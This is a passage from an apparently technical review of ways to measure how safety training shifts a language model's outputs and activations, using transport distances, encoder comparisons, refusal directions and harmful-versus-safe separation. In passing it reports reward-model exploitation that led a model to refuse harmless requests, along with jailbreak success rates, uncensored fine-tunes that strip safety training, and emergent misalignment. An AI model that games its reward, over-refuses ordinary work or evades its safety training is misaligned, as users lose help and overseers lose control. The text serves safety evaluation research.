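The guarantee rules out a distance of exactly zero, but a dangerous change could still produce a tiny one. It also doesn't cover the version of the distance that people compute in practice, which uses a limited number of directions and curves. The proof relies on causal states, so it would need a further assumption to cover Dream, the encoder that Kornhardt and colleagues recommend, which processes text in both directions.

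### How SOL performed

All the experiments concern the quality of generated text, mostly web pages and news. Nobody has published a test of SOL on safety training.

**Early and late edits.** Kornhardt and colleagues first confirmed that transport distances computed from the last state are also more sensitive to late edits than to early ones. They replaced ten tokens in texts of up to 256 tokens and computed an ordinary sliced Wasserstein distance between GPT-2's last states. The distance was 0.97 for unedited text, 2.55 when the replaced tokens were at the start and 23.92 when they were at the end.

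They then tested SOL by shuffling 20% of the tokens within either the first or the last 5% of each text. These are the increases over undamaged text:

| Encoder | Type | Shuffled near the start | Shuffled near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Causal | +52% | +1% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Causal | +135% | +5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Causal | +112% | +4% |
| Dream 7B | Both directions | +80% | +85% |

With the causal encoders, SOL gives more weight to early edits, the opposite of MAUVE's bias, because an edit near the start alters every state after it and one near the end alters only a few. SOL with GPT-2 would probably register a new refusal at the start of an answer and could easily miss a dangerous detail added to the last sentence. Dream weights early and late edits far more evenly, which is one of the main reasons the researchers recommend it. They also tried feeding each text to OLMo twice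 and using only the second copy's states. That made late edits count about twice as much as early ones, and SOL then favored text generated at a temperature of 1.3, rather than the 0.9 it favored with the normal encoding.

A model suffers from mode collapse when it keeps producing the same few outputs. To simulate this, the researchers gradually replaced 3,000 web texts with copies of a single one. SOL rose sharply, but two common quality measures failed to detect the change. The variety of words within each text stayed the same, and generative perplexity, which measures how surprising the texts are to a reference model, improved from 14.1 to 8.9. Safety training might cause a similar collapse if a model learns to give one stock refusal to everything.

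**Sample size.** With GPT-2, SOL stabilized at about 1,000 directions and 1,000 curves. Up to roughly 5,000 texts, most of the remaining variation came from which texts the researchers sampled. MAUVE was less stable because its value depends on both the number of texts and the number of clusters. SOL still has a baseline distance, since two separate sets of 5,000 real web texts scored 0.20 with GPT-2 and 2.07 with Dream. Computing the states took 71 seconds with GPT-2 and 376 with Dream, while computing the distance took about a second at GPT-2's settings.

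**Human rankings.** Kornhardt and colleagues reused the human judgments from the original MAUVE study, which compared eight combinations of GPT-2 model and sampling method. The table shows the lowest rank correlation they found when they moved each system's score up or down by one standard deviation, with texts of up to 1,024 tokens:

| Method and encoder | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
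| MAUVE, GPT-2 Large | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.762 |
| SOL, GPT-2 Large | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.786 |
| MAUVE, Dream 7B | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.786 |
| SOL, Dream 7B | 0.952 | 0.762 | 0.905 |

With only eight systems, two different correlations must differ by at least 0.024, so SOL's lead over MAUVE with GPT-2 is very small. Switching SOL's encoder from GPT-2 to Dream made a larger difference on two of the three questions. At 256 tokens, the maximum length the human judges saw, SOL with Dream reached 0.976, 0.857 and 0.976. He and colleagues had obtained the same three figures from MAUVE with ELECTRA, though without the worst-case adjustment. A better encoder may therefore help about as much as a better distance.

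### Do encoders agree?

Kornhardt and colleagues also scored a large number of text generators with three encoders. Here are two of them, one that writes a token at a time and one diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines the whole text in steps. Lower scores mean that the output is closer to real web text:

| Generator | GPT-2 Large | OLMo 2 1B | Dream 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-by-token model | 1.06 | 7.45 | 22.21 |
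| Diffusion model (LDDM-U) | 1.01 | 6.85 | 24.21 |

The same texts score about 20 times higher with Dream than with GPT-2, so the researchers compare scores only within one encoder. Dividing by each encoder's baseline removes the difference in scale, but the token-by-token model still scores 5 times the baseline with GPT-2 and 11 times with Dream. The order of the two models also depends on the encoder. The diffusion model ranks ahead with OLMo and, only slightly, with GPT-2, while the token-by-token model ranks ahead with Dream.

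When Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled 1% of the words in each text, the squared distance rose by 46% with GPT-2 but by only 2% to 6% with BGE, GTE and E5, which are encoders built for search and similarity. They count this against the three encoders, because SOL is supposed to detect any difference between two sources. But an evaluator who doesn't want to count paraphrase as a change may see it as an advantage, as long as the encoder still separates a refusal from an answer. The result for NeoBERT, another text encoder, is more worrying, because its distance fell by about 6% when the researchers raised the share of junk tokens inserted into the texts from 20% to 50%.

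Supporters of embedding distances can cite *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025), which reports a consistent ranking of models across three encoders. The study measured how much a model's response changes when somebody rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. The researchers embedded the responses to two wordings and defined drift as one minus their cosine similarity. Across nine models, average drift ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.65 for GPT-Neo, a small older model.

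Li and colleagues' results are useful evidence that large differences between models survive a change of encoder, but weaker evidence that small ones do. The five models with the least drift averaged between 0.42 and 0.46, and the other four were above 0.58, so most reasonable encoders would probably separate the two groups. When they compared only GPT-3.5 Turbo and MythoMax-13B, both in the low-drift group, the three encoders gave p-values of 0.005, 0.051 and 0.007. With the second encoder, the difference was not significant at the usual 5% threshold. The encoders also differed visibly on which rewordings caused the most drift.

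All three encoders belong to the Sentence-BERT family, so they may miss the same differences between texts. Similar results from a search encoder, a causal language model and a bidirectional one would be much more convincing. The study changed the prompts and kept each model fixed, so it doesn't show whether different encoders give similar results when measuring the effects of training.

### A robustness check

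An evaluator can find out how much a result depends on the encoder before relying on it.

A check of whether the result depends on the embedding should start with several encoders of different kinds, preferably none from the same family as the model under test. He et al. found that likelihood-based scores favored text from the scoring model's own family. Nobody seems to have tested whether embedding distances have a similar bias, but the risk is easy to avoid.

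The next step is to plant changes of a known kind. The evaluator draws two samples of responses from the original model, leaves one alone and edits the other. The samples need to be separate because, as He and colleagues point out, a set compared with itself gets a perfect score, so any edit at all would look like a successful detection. Useful edits include:

- rewording refusals without changing their meaning
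- replacing refusals with compliant answers
- changing one important detail in a long answer, such as a dose
- making the same edit at the start, in the middle and at the end.

Each edit should affect a known share of responses, perhaps 1%, 5% and 20%. If an encoder gives a larger distance when refusals are reworded than when the same number are replaced with compliant answers, it is unsuitable for measuring safety.

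Planted changes also allow distances from different encoders to be expressed in a common unit. In the three-response example, turning 1% of polite refusals into compliance adds 0.002 to W1 with encoder A and 0.008 with encoder B. The update that made the model comply 30% of the time scored 0.06 and 0.24, which both convert to 30%. The update that made it curt scored 0.24 and 0.06, which convert to 120% and 7.5%. The first figure is impossible and the two disagree, so this update cannot have only turned polite refusals into compliance. Sampling error would make real conversions less exact, but a large disagreement would still suggest that the update made some other change.

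Length and style need their own controls, since refusals tend to be shorter than answers. The evaluator can compare refusals only with refusals and answers only with answers, and report the change in the refusal rate separately. The evaluator can also have a third model rewrite every response in the same plain style, then measure the distance again. If most of the distance disappears, the shift was mainly in style. The evaluator would have to check a sample of the rewrites by hand, because the rewriting model might soften harmful content or refuse to rewrite it. Removing the effect of length entirely would go too far, since refusing often directly shortens a response.

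The evaluator should rank the checkpoints or updates by distance with each encoder and publish all the rankings. If the rankings match, the choice of encoder probably doesn't affect the conclusion. If two encoders rank a pair of checkpoints differently, the evaluator can read the responses that moved furthest under each one, which should show whether the difference comes from tone or from safety.

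## Comparing a model's internal representations

An evaluator with access to both models' weights can compare the models' own activation vectors without an outside encoder. Supporters argue that activations can reveal changes that a limited sample of responses misses. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning models on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code, made them misbehave much more broadly. An internal feature representing a "toxic persona" distinguished the misaligned models from the others. Sometimes it predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before sampled responses showed any.

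Critics reply that activations can also differ without much effect on behavior. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme version of this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* If two models give exactly the same output probabilities, then under a mild condition their final vectors differ only by an invertible linear transformation. But when the probabilities differ even slightly, there may be no linear transformation relating the two sets of vectors, however small the KL divergence. In the proof, both models are so confident in the same answer that it hardly matters which wrong answers lie nearby in the vector space. The proof shows only that this is possible, and safety training probably doesn't rearrange a model so thoroughly, because it starts from existing weights.

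*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Fine-tuning left the geometry of the vectors mostly intact but changed the features substantially. A small distance between activations therefore doesn't prove that training left the model's internals unchanged.

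### Paired activations

Two checkpoints of one model are easier to compare than two unrelated models. Running both on the same prompts pairs each activation vector from the original model with one from the safety-trained model. The checkpoints also share an architecture, and the safety-trained model starts from the original's weights, so each coordinate should mean roughly the same thing in both. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this by showing that directions for character traits extracted from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B still steer the finished chat model.

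The natural measure is the distance that each prompt's vector moves:

paired displacement = √(average over prompts of |vector after − vector before|²)

W2 between the two sets of vectors can never be larger:

1. Pair each prompt's old vector with its new one. Every prompt has the same weight in both sets, so this is a valid coupling.
2. The cost of this coupling, with squared distance as the ground cost, is the average squared displacement.
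3. W2 squared is the cost of the cheapest coupling, so it is the same or less.

It can be much less. Suppose there are two prompts, whose activations lie on a single axis and swap places during training:

| | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before | −1 | 1 |
| After | 1 | −1 |

Each prompt's activation moved by 2, so the paired displacement is 2. But the two models have the same set of activations, so W2 is zero. If the later layers turn any vector near −1 into a refusal, the trained model now refuses the benign request and answers the harmful one. Pooling responses across prompts can hide a reversal in the same way.

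The paired measure is usually the better choice when both models can be run on the same prompts. It needs no transport plan, and the sampling error of the average squared displacement shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension. Its baseline is also zero, apart from rounding, because an unchanged model produces the same activations each time it processes a given prompt.

In small samples, W2 and the paired displacement often agree. If no prompt's vector moves further than half the smallest gap between any two original vectors, the optimal plan pairs each prompt with itself, so W2 equals the paired displacement. This condition is easy to meet because long vectors from varied prompts tend to lie far apart. W2 between the full representation distributions could still be much smaller.

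W2 is still useful when the two models' activations have no natural pairing, for example because the models' logs contain different prompts or because each model wrote its own responses. In the second case, the evaluator can restore the pairing by having both models read the same response, as Qi and colleagues did for per-token KL.

Published analyses often use cruder measures. *DataRx* (2026) projects activations onto two dimensions and measures how far their center moves during fine-tuning. The safety examples that its method ranked highest generally moved the center further than those it ranked lowest. This distance is never larger than W2, and it is also zero when two prompts swap places. *SafeSteer* (2026) plots last-layer activations for 300 general prompts in two dimensions, and the points from before and after its safety training overlap almost entirely. The researchers take this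 as evidence that training preserved the model's general abilities. But the points can overlap even if individual prompts moved, and the paired displacement on the same 300 prompts would show whether they did.

### Shifts unrelated to safety

The prompt format can change activations as much as training does. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. At each layer, Nakamura subtracted the base model's activations from the tuned model's and counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the squared length of the differences. When only the tuned model received a chat template, this count was 2.0 to 3.9 times as high as when both did. With matching templates, it averaged between 12 and 17, out of more than 3,500 dimensions. A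 mismatched template would also distort W2 and the paired displacement, since they use the same vectors.

Even with matching templates, most of the remaining shift was a single average movement shared by harmful and benign prompts. Nakamura removed it by subtracting the benign prompts' average shift from each harmful prompt's shift. Suppose training moves every harmful prompt by 3 units along one axis and 1 along another, and every benign prompt by 3 units along the first axis only. The shifts are almost the same size, about 3.16 and 3. After the subtraction, the harmful prompts have a shift of 1 and the benign prompts have none.

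The main direction of these corrected shifts was similar to the "refusal direction", which earlier research had defined as the difference between a tuned model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The cosine similarity was 0.50 to 0.86, compared with 0.18 to 0.39 before the subtraction. Some of this similarity is built in, because both calculations subtract the tuned model's average activation on benign prompts. A stronger test is to remove directions from the tuned model's activations and see whether it still refuses. Nakamura did this in a band of middle layers, with 100 new harmful prompts:

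| Model | Refusal rate | Without the 3 largest directions of the shift | Without 3 random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 97% | 80% | 94% |
| Gemma | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Qwen | 96% | 54% | 95% |

Some of the shift clearly affects refusals, but the size of a movement poorly predicts how much it affects them. In Llama, removing the largest direction alone lowered the refusal rate to 84%, while removing the second largest left it at 99%. Euclidean distance counts movement in both directions equally, so a large displacement may mostly be movement that doesn't affect refusals.

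### Does safety training mainly move unsafe inputs?

The idea that safety training acts mainly on unsafe inputs comes largely from Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They built an artificial language in which each input combines a task with a subject, because a word like "design" is harmless next to "cycle" but dangerous next to "bomb". They trained a small transformer to perform the tasks, then to output a "null" token for unsafe combinations. For this safety training, they compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which also trains the model away from unsafe answers. They then ran 500 safe and unsafe instructions through Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and the chat versions of both.

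For each input and layer, they computed

τ = distance to the average unsafe activation − distance to the average safe activation

An input whose vector is 5 units from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe average has a τ of 3. After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in deeper layers, and stronger training methods separated them further. These clusters show how one model's activations are arranged, not how far apart two models are, and greater separation doesn't necessarily mean the model is safer.

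The unsafe cluster also changed shape. A single direction came to account for nearly 62% of the variance among unsafe activations, compared with 12% for safe ones. The weight changes in the last layers had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. Successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) had activations close to those of safe inputs, and the weight changes hardly affected them. An evaluator who measures displacement only on plainly worded harmful requests could therefore find a large shift in a model that is still easy to jailbreak.

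Later research supports this for some training methods. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned models further on refusals, either with LoRA or by updating all the weights. They measured how far the last token's activation moved at each layer on 400 benign and jailbreak instructions. LoRA moved activations less than full training did on benign instructions, and more on jailbreaks. This is a rare measurement of activations immediately before and after safety training. The average displacement is an upper bound on W1 between the two sets of activations, though it isn't itself a transport distance.

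The displacement on benign inputs corresponded to real damage. For Llama-3.1-8B, these were the results when the training data contained only safety examples:

| | Successful jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 18.30% | 54.48 |
| LoRA | 0.45% | 53.49 |
| All weights | 0.05% | 9.34 |

The fully trained models often refused harmless requests. In most layers, LoRA changed the weights more than full training did, so the size of the weight change would have been a misleading measure of the damage.

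Other results complicate the 2024 findings. The shift Nakamura measured was mostly common to harmful and benign prompts, though it included the effects of instruction tuning. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025), which builds on the 2024 study, analyzes the shift from safety fine-tuning as several orthogonal directions rather than one. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* found that safety training, unlike every other task in the study, disrupted features mostly in earlier layers, whereas Jain and colleagues saw the clearest clusters in deeper layers. These findings may be compatible, since a change in an early layer can grow as later layers process it. But an evaluator who measures only the last layer could misjudge where the change began.

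### When the coordinates don't match

Separately trained models don't share a coordinate system for their activations. Swapping two neurons in a network, along with their connections, changes its activation vectors but none of its outputs. W2 between the activations of two separately trained models can therefore be large even if the models produce identical outputs, and it is undefined if the vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

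Gromov-Wasserstein distances avoid this problem by comparing distances within each model. Suppose a coupling pairs x with y and x′ with y′, where x and x′ are activations from the first model and y and y′ are activations from the second. Then

GW² = smallest average, over all couplings, of [distance(x, x′) − distance(y, y′)]²

Rotating every vector in one model leaves the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the two models unchanged. Vayer (2020), in *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces*, notes that this method doesn't need to compare a point in one space with a point in the other, but that it is even harder to compute than ordinary optimal transport.

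For two checkpoints of one model, Gromov-Wasserstein discards useful information. Suppose three requests lie on a line:

| | Harmful | Borderline | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| After | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Training moved the borderline request from near the harmful one to near the benign one, and the paired displacement is √(1/3), or about 0.58. But the distances between the requests are 1, 2 and 3 in both models, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is zero because the plan can match one model's harmful request with the other's benign one. An evaluator who doubts that the two models' coordinates match but has the same prompts for both can use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which keeps each prompt matched with itself and ignores rotations and overall scale.

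Dandapanthula, Podkopaev and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures*, studied a version that compares inner products instead of distances. Like the Gaussian formula for W2, their results depend only on means and covariances. When both means are zero, the distance reduces to

√(sum over k of [kth largest variance in model 1 − kth largest variance in model 2]²)

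where the variances are those along each model's principal directions. This would probably detect the kind of change in shape that Jain and colleagues saw in the unsafe cluster, but not a change in the cluster's direction.

Researchers compared the language model BERT with 23 distilled versions, which are usually smaller models trained to imitate it. They used 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news texts. When the Gaussians fitted to the models' activations have nonzero means, the method gives upper and lower bounds on the distance between them. These bounds differed by at most 1.50% of the upper bound for the reviews and 3.65% for the news. The bounds are tight for the fitted Gaussians, but the true activations may not be Gaussian. Some small versions preserved BERT's distribution almost as well as larger ones did.

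The distance should fall as CKA, a similarity score, rises. The correlation between them was −0.504 for the reviews but only −0.198 for the news, and the news result was not statistically significant. So discarding the pairing between inputs can substantially change which models appear close to the original.

*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) uses transport to match whole networks. Its method moves neurons rather than prompts, and represents each neuron by its activations across all the prompts. The ground cost between two neurons is low when their activations rise and fall together. The total cost of the optimal plan between two layers' neurons becomes the cost of matching those layers. A second transport problem uses these costs to match all the layers at once, so one layer in a shallow model can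 correspond to several in a deep one.

The test used 2,552 prompts and models from the Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 families. Each match between two models was used to reconstruct one model's activations from the other's on held-out prompts. Across six pairs of models, the correlation between real and reconstructed activations was between 0.383 and 0.558, which was 0.007 to 0.053 higher than when each layer was matched separately. The method also matched early layers with early layers and late layers with late ones. However, randomly shuffling the layer matches lowered the correlation by only 0.009 to 0.048, so the correlation depends little on which layers the method matches.

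None of these experiments compared stages of safety training. The closest was a small test in which Shah and Khosla added a third level to match 154 pretraining checkpoints from two runs of Pythia-14M, a very small model. Checkpoints from similar points in the two runs mostly matched. A model's layers already correspond before and after safety training, so using transport to match them probably adds little. It also takes a lot of computation, since comparing two 32-layer models requires solving 1,024 neuron-level transport problems before the layer-level one.

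### Which shift predicts behavior better?

Existing evidence only partly answers the practical question of whether a shift in a model's activations predicts its later behavior better than a shift in its outputs that takes the same effort to measure. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examined fine-tuning on reasoning data, which weakened safety. The researchers projected the shift in each harmful prompt's activations onto a "safety direction". Prompts whose activations moved further away from that direction had larger increases in harmfulness scores. Unlike a distance, this measure has a sign. The study compared activations and responses from the same checkpoint, so it didn't test whether activations predict later behavior. In the image-classification experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, KL tracked forgetting much more closely than changes in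 activations did.

The experiment closest to a direct test is by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. For each, they averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. They converted this average into related words and also added it to the model's activations to see how its responses changed. An AI agent with these results had to work out what the model had been trained for, while other agents could only compare the two models' responses:

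| Agent | Extra prompts allowed | Identified the general purpose | Identified specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Responses only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is strong evidence that activations can contain information that is hard to find by prompting. But the two methods didn't use equal computation, because the activation differences required running both models on 10,000 texts. The agent also used the content of the shift, not its size, so the result doesn't show that measuring a distance would have worked. The traces were much weaker after broader training. Ordinary chat tuning left few or none, and when the training data included an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. Safety training that mixes in plenty of general data may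 be just as hard to detect this way.

A fairer test would use several dozen checkpoints from different safety-training runs and give both measures the same number of tokens. With 2,000 tokens per checkpoint, an evaluator could record activations for twenty 100-token prompts or sample ten 200-token responses, not counting the prompts for those responses. The evaluator would compute the paired displacement from the activations, using matching templates and subtracting the benign shift, and a transport distance from the responses. Each measure should then be used to predict later behavior, such as the rate of harmful responses to new jailbreaks or after a customer fine-tunes the model further. If displacement predicted this better than transport distance on training runs that the evaluator hadn't used to choose the layer or the distance, that would justify giving auditors access to weights.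 If it didn't, sampled responses would be enough for this purpose, and auditors could reserve internal access for finding out why a model had changed.

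## Whether a larger shift means a safer model

Because a distance has no sign, training that strengthens a model's safety can produce the same value as training that removes it. Training unrelated to safety can also produce a large distance, as training on ordinary tasks did in the audit by Richter and colleagues.

### Splitting W1 by direction

If responses have harm scores, an evaluator can recover the direction from the cumulative curves that give W1. At each boundary between two ratings, take the share of responses below the boundary after training and subtract the share before. A positive gap means that probability crossed the boundary toward safer ratings, and a negative gap means that it crossed toward more harmful ones. Then

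movement toward safer ratings = sum of the positive gaps

movement toward worse ratings = sum of the negative gaps, without their minus signs

W1 = movement toward safer + movement toward worse

change in average rating = movement toward worse − movement toward safer

Suppose half of a model's responses have rating 2 and half have rating 3. After training, half have rating 1 and half have rating 4:

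| Boundary | Share below, before | Share below, after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Between 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The average rating is 2.5 before and after training, so a developer who tracked only the average would miss that half the responses are now fully harmful. W1 is 1, but it would also be 1 if every response had become one step safer. Splitting W1 by direction gives half a step toward safer ratings and half a step toward more harmful ones.

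Every optimal transport plan gives the same split. If a plan moved probability both ways across a boundary, canceling the opposing moves would reduce the total distance, so the plan would not be optimal. The split therefore counts only net movement, and when prompts are pooled, those whose responses became safer can still cancel out those whose responses became worse.

Computing the split for each prompt and averaging avoids this problem but makes sampling error more important. The last two equations imply that movement toward worse ratings is half of W1 plus half the change in the average. Sampling doesn't bias the change in the average, but it inflates W1, so each part of the split is too large by half of W1's bias. For example, with five responses per prompt, the unchanged model that refuses half the time has an average baseline distance of 0.25, so it would appear to move about 0.12 toward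 refusing and 0.12 toward complying. An evaluator should therefore compute the same split between two samples from the original model.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average and make it misleading. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, when they studied how to make a trained classifier forget chosen examples. They first raised its loss on those examples, then restored its accuracy on similar ones it was supposed to keep. During the second stage, a standard method held the average loss on the forgotten examples steady, but the classifier's accuracy on them rose anyway, because some losses fell almost to zero while others increased. For example, a loss of 2 means the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.14. If half the losses fall from 2 to 0.1 and the other half rise to 3.9, the average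 is still 2, but the correct label now has a probability of 0.90 on half the examples.

Text embeddings don't lie on a line, so movement between them doesn't divide naturally into two directions. An evaluator could give every response a harm score and record whether each move in the transport plan raises or lowers it. The net change is the same for every plan because it equals the difference in average score. But the amount moved in each direction depends on the plan, and the optimal plan pairs responses by similarity rather than harm.

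### Separation between safe and harmful prompts

The main evidence that a distance can indicate safety comes from a different measurement, the distance between a single model's activations on safe prompts and those on harmful prompts.

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, explain why safety training separates the groups. Methods that learn from preferences make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, and in doing so estimate a divergence between the two distributions. They show that this divergence is total variation for KTO, a common method, and Jensen-Shannon for BCO, another method. If the preferred response is a refusal for every harmful prompt and an answer for every safe one, the model can learn the preferences only by telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Training on such data produced more separation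 than training on ordinary preference data. Models with more separation also resisted attacks better, and the researchers call separation a "statistically significant indicator for model safety".

Like the clusters that Jain and colleagues found, separation describes one model, not the shift between two. If training moves every activation by the same large vector, the shift is large but the separation doesn't change. The two quantities are related if both are transport distances, because the triangle inequality gives

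change in separation ≤ shift on harmful prompts + shift on safe prompts

A large increase in separation therefore requires a large shift, but a large shift doesn't imply any increase in separation.

Haldar and colleagues measured separation with the Bhattacharyya distance, which isn't a transport distance. It is the negative logarithm of the overlap between two distributions. For two bell curves of equal width, it equals the distance between their centers in standard deviations, squared and divided by eight. Halving the width of both curves without moving their centers quadruples the Bhattacharyya distance but leaves W2 unchanged.

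A second paper, from an overlapping team, gives figures for more models. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, safety-trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B in 22 ways, using preference pairs, scores from a learned reward model, or both. Most of the methods estimate a particular divergence. The separation was 2.48 before training. These are five of the results afterwards:

| Training signal | Divergence or method | Separation | Successful attacks, GCG | Successful attacks, SALAD |
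|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Total variation | 18.04 | 3.4% | 30.0% |
| Both | Reverse KL | 16.65 | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Reward model | Pearson χ² | 6.31 | 1.5% | 17.0% |
| Preferences | DPO | 5.77 | 37.2% | 78.9% |
| Reward model | Total variation | 4.02 | 56.3% | 87.6% |

GCG is an attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request, and SALAD is a large collection of harmful questions. Across all 22 versions, the correlation between separation and attack success is −0.78 for GCG and −0.75 for SALAD. The link is fairly strong but has large exceptions. The version with the most separation failed on 30% of the SALAD questions, nearly twice the rate of a version with about a third as much separation.

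The paper also assumes that separation is a sign of robustness without testing this. Its overall robustness score is the average of separation (rescaled to 0–100), resistance to the two attacks, and accuracy at recognizing toxic text. The version with a separation of 18.04 scores 81.1, and the one with 6.31 scores 65.8. If separation were left out of the average, they would score 74.7 and 79.5, which would reverse their ranking.

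The link was weaker across models from different developers. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), a Google study, covered 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They included base models, instruction-tuned models, and models whose safety training somebody had tried to remove. The researchers measured the separation between harmful and benign content in each model and tested how often it complied with 20 harmful requests.

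Models with more separation complied less often, with a correlation of −0.546 (p = 0.043). Separation accounted for about 30% of the variation in compliance. With only 14 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.02 to −0.83. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was −0.423 and not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The researchers also used thresholds on separation to detect altered safety training and classified 10 of the 14 models correctly.

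A large separation does not guarantee that a model is safe. DarkIdol, a fine-tuned version that its developer advertises as uncensored, complied with harmful requests 97% of the time, even though its separation was 5.45 on the study's scale, compared with 0.5 to 1.4 for base models and some other uncensored versions. It probably still distinguished harmful requests from benign ones but no longer refused the harmful ones.

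### Changes that developers don't want

Some of the shift from training is a side effect, commonly a loss of variety in the model's responses. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured variety at each training stage of OLMo-2-7B, an earlier model from the OLMo family. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and fed them one after another to a second model. Similar responses lower the variety score because the earlier ones make the last one easier to predict. Incoherent text also lowers the score, so random words don't count as variety.

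| Stage | Score on everyday requests | Score on prompts chosen to test variety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After preference training | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| Final model | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Most of the loss in variety came during the supervised fine-tuning stages. These stages taught the model general skills as well as safety, and the base model received its prompts in a different format, so the results don't show how much variety safety training alone removes.

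Losing variety does little harm on dangerous requests, where one good refusal is enough, but it makes a model less useful for suggesting story ideas. W1 between the old and new responses would reflect this loss as a shift, but wouldn't show that the responses had become less varied. An evaluator can check this by using the same encoder to measure the average distance between two responses from the same model to the same prompt, once before training and again after. If this average falls, the responses have become more alike.

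Refusing harmless requests is a more obvious failure. In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, a smaller Qwen model trained only on a reward model's scores refused to explain how recycling could reduce a person's carbon footprint. Haldar and colleagues attribute such blanket refusals to the model exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. A harm scale would miss this change because a refusal and a harmless answer both get the safest rating. An embedding distance would detect it, but the distance might be similar for a model that had started writing better answers.

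Treating every change as damage can make training worse. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied models from which private or dangerous knowledge had been removed. Later fine-tuning can bring this knowledge back. Some defenses try to prevent this and use a KL penalty to keep the fine-tuned model close to a reference model on other topics. If the reference is the model from before fine-tuning, the penalty also discourages useful learning. Li and colleagues instead applied the same fine-tuning update to the reference, so the changes common to both models canceled out.

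Both references were about equally effective at preventing the knowledge from returning. Compared with no defense, the updated reference raised accuracy on new tasks by an average of 3.5 percentage points, while the old reference lowered it.

A developer could use a similar control to measure safety training. They would train one copy of the starting checkpoint on the safety data and another on an equal amount of ordinary data. The distance between the two copies would leave out most changes that any further training causes, such as a new formatting style. This would require an extra training run, but it would isolate the effects of safety training better than a comparison with the starting checkpoint.

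### Two shifts or one ratio

Reporting the shift on harmful prompts beside the shift on benign ones shows whether training had its largest effect where the developer wanted it. An evaluator who already divides prompts into strata has both numbers. It may be tempting to divide the first by the second, so that a high ratio would mean well-targeted training. The ratio has the advantage that the scale of the encoder's vectors doesn't affect it. However, these five invented models show how much it can hide:

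| What changed | Shift on harmful prompts | Shift on benign prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses many more harmful requests | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Complies with many more harmful requests | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |
| Refuses slightly more harmful requests | 0.06 | 0.005 | 12 |
| Refuses many more requests of both kinds | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Refuses more harmful requests and explains harmless topics better | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |

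The ratio is the same for the model that became much safer, the one that became much more dangerous and the one that barely changed. It also penalizes the model that improved its harmless answers as much as the one that started refusing harmless requests.

Sampling error makes the ratio even less reliable. If the true shifts are 0.50 on harmful prompts and 0.05 on benign ones, the ratio should be 10, but if sampling adds 0.10 to each distance, it falls to 4. Small errors can also raise the ratio when the benign shift is close to zero. Estimating that shift as 0.01 instead of 0.02 would double the ratio. A developer could also raise the ratio without improving safety, by training the model to word its refusals of harmful requests so unusually that the encoder places them far from the old ones.

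Reporting the two shifts separately, each with its baseline distance, avoids most of these problems. For harmful prompts, the evaluator should also report how much of the shift went up the harm scale and how much went down, and for benign prompts, the change in the refusal rate. Borderline requests should be reported separately, because either a refusal or a full answer can be wrong. A ratio might still help a developer choose among dozens of similar checkpoints, once these other figures have shown that they all became safer.

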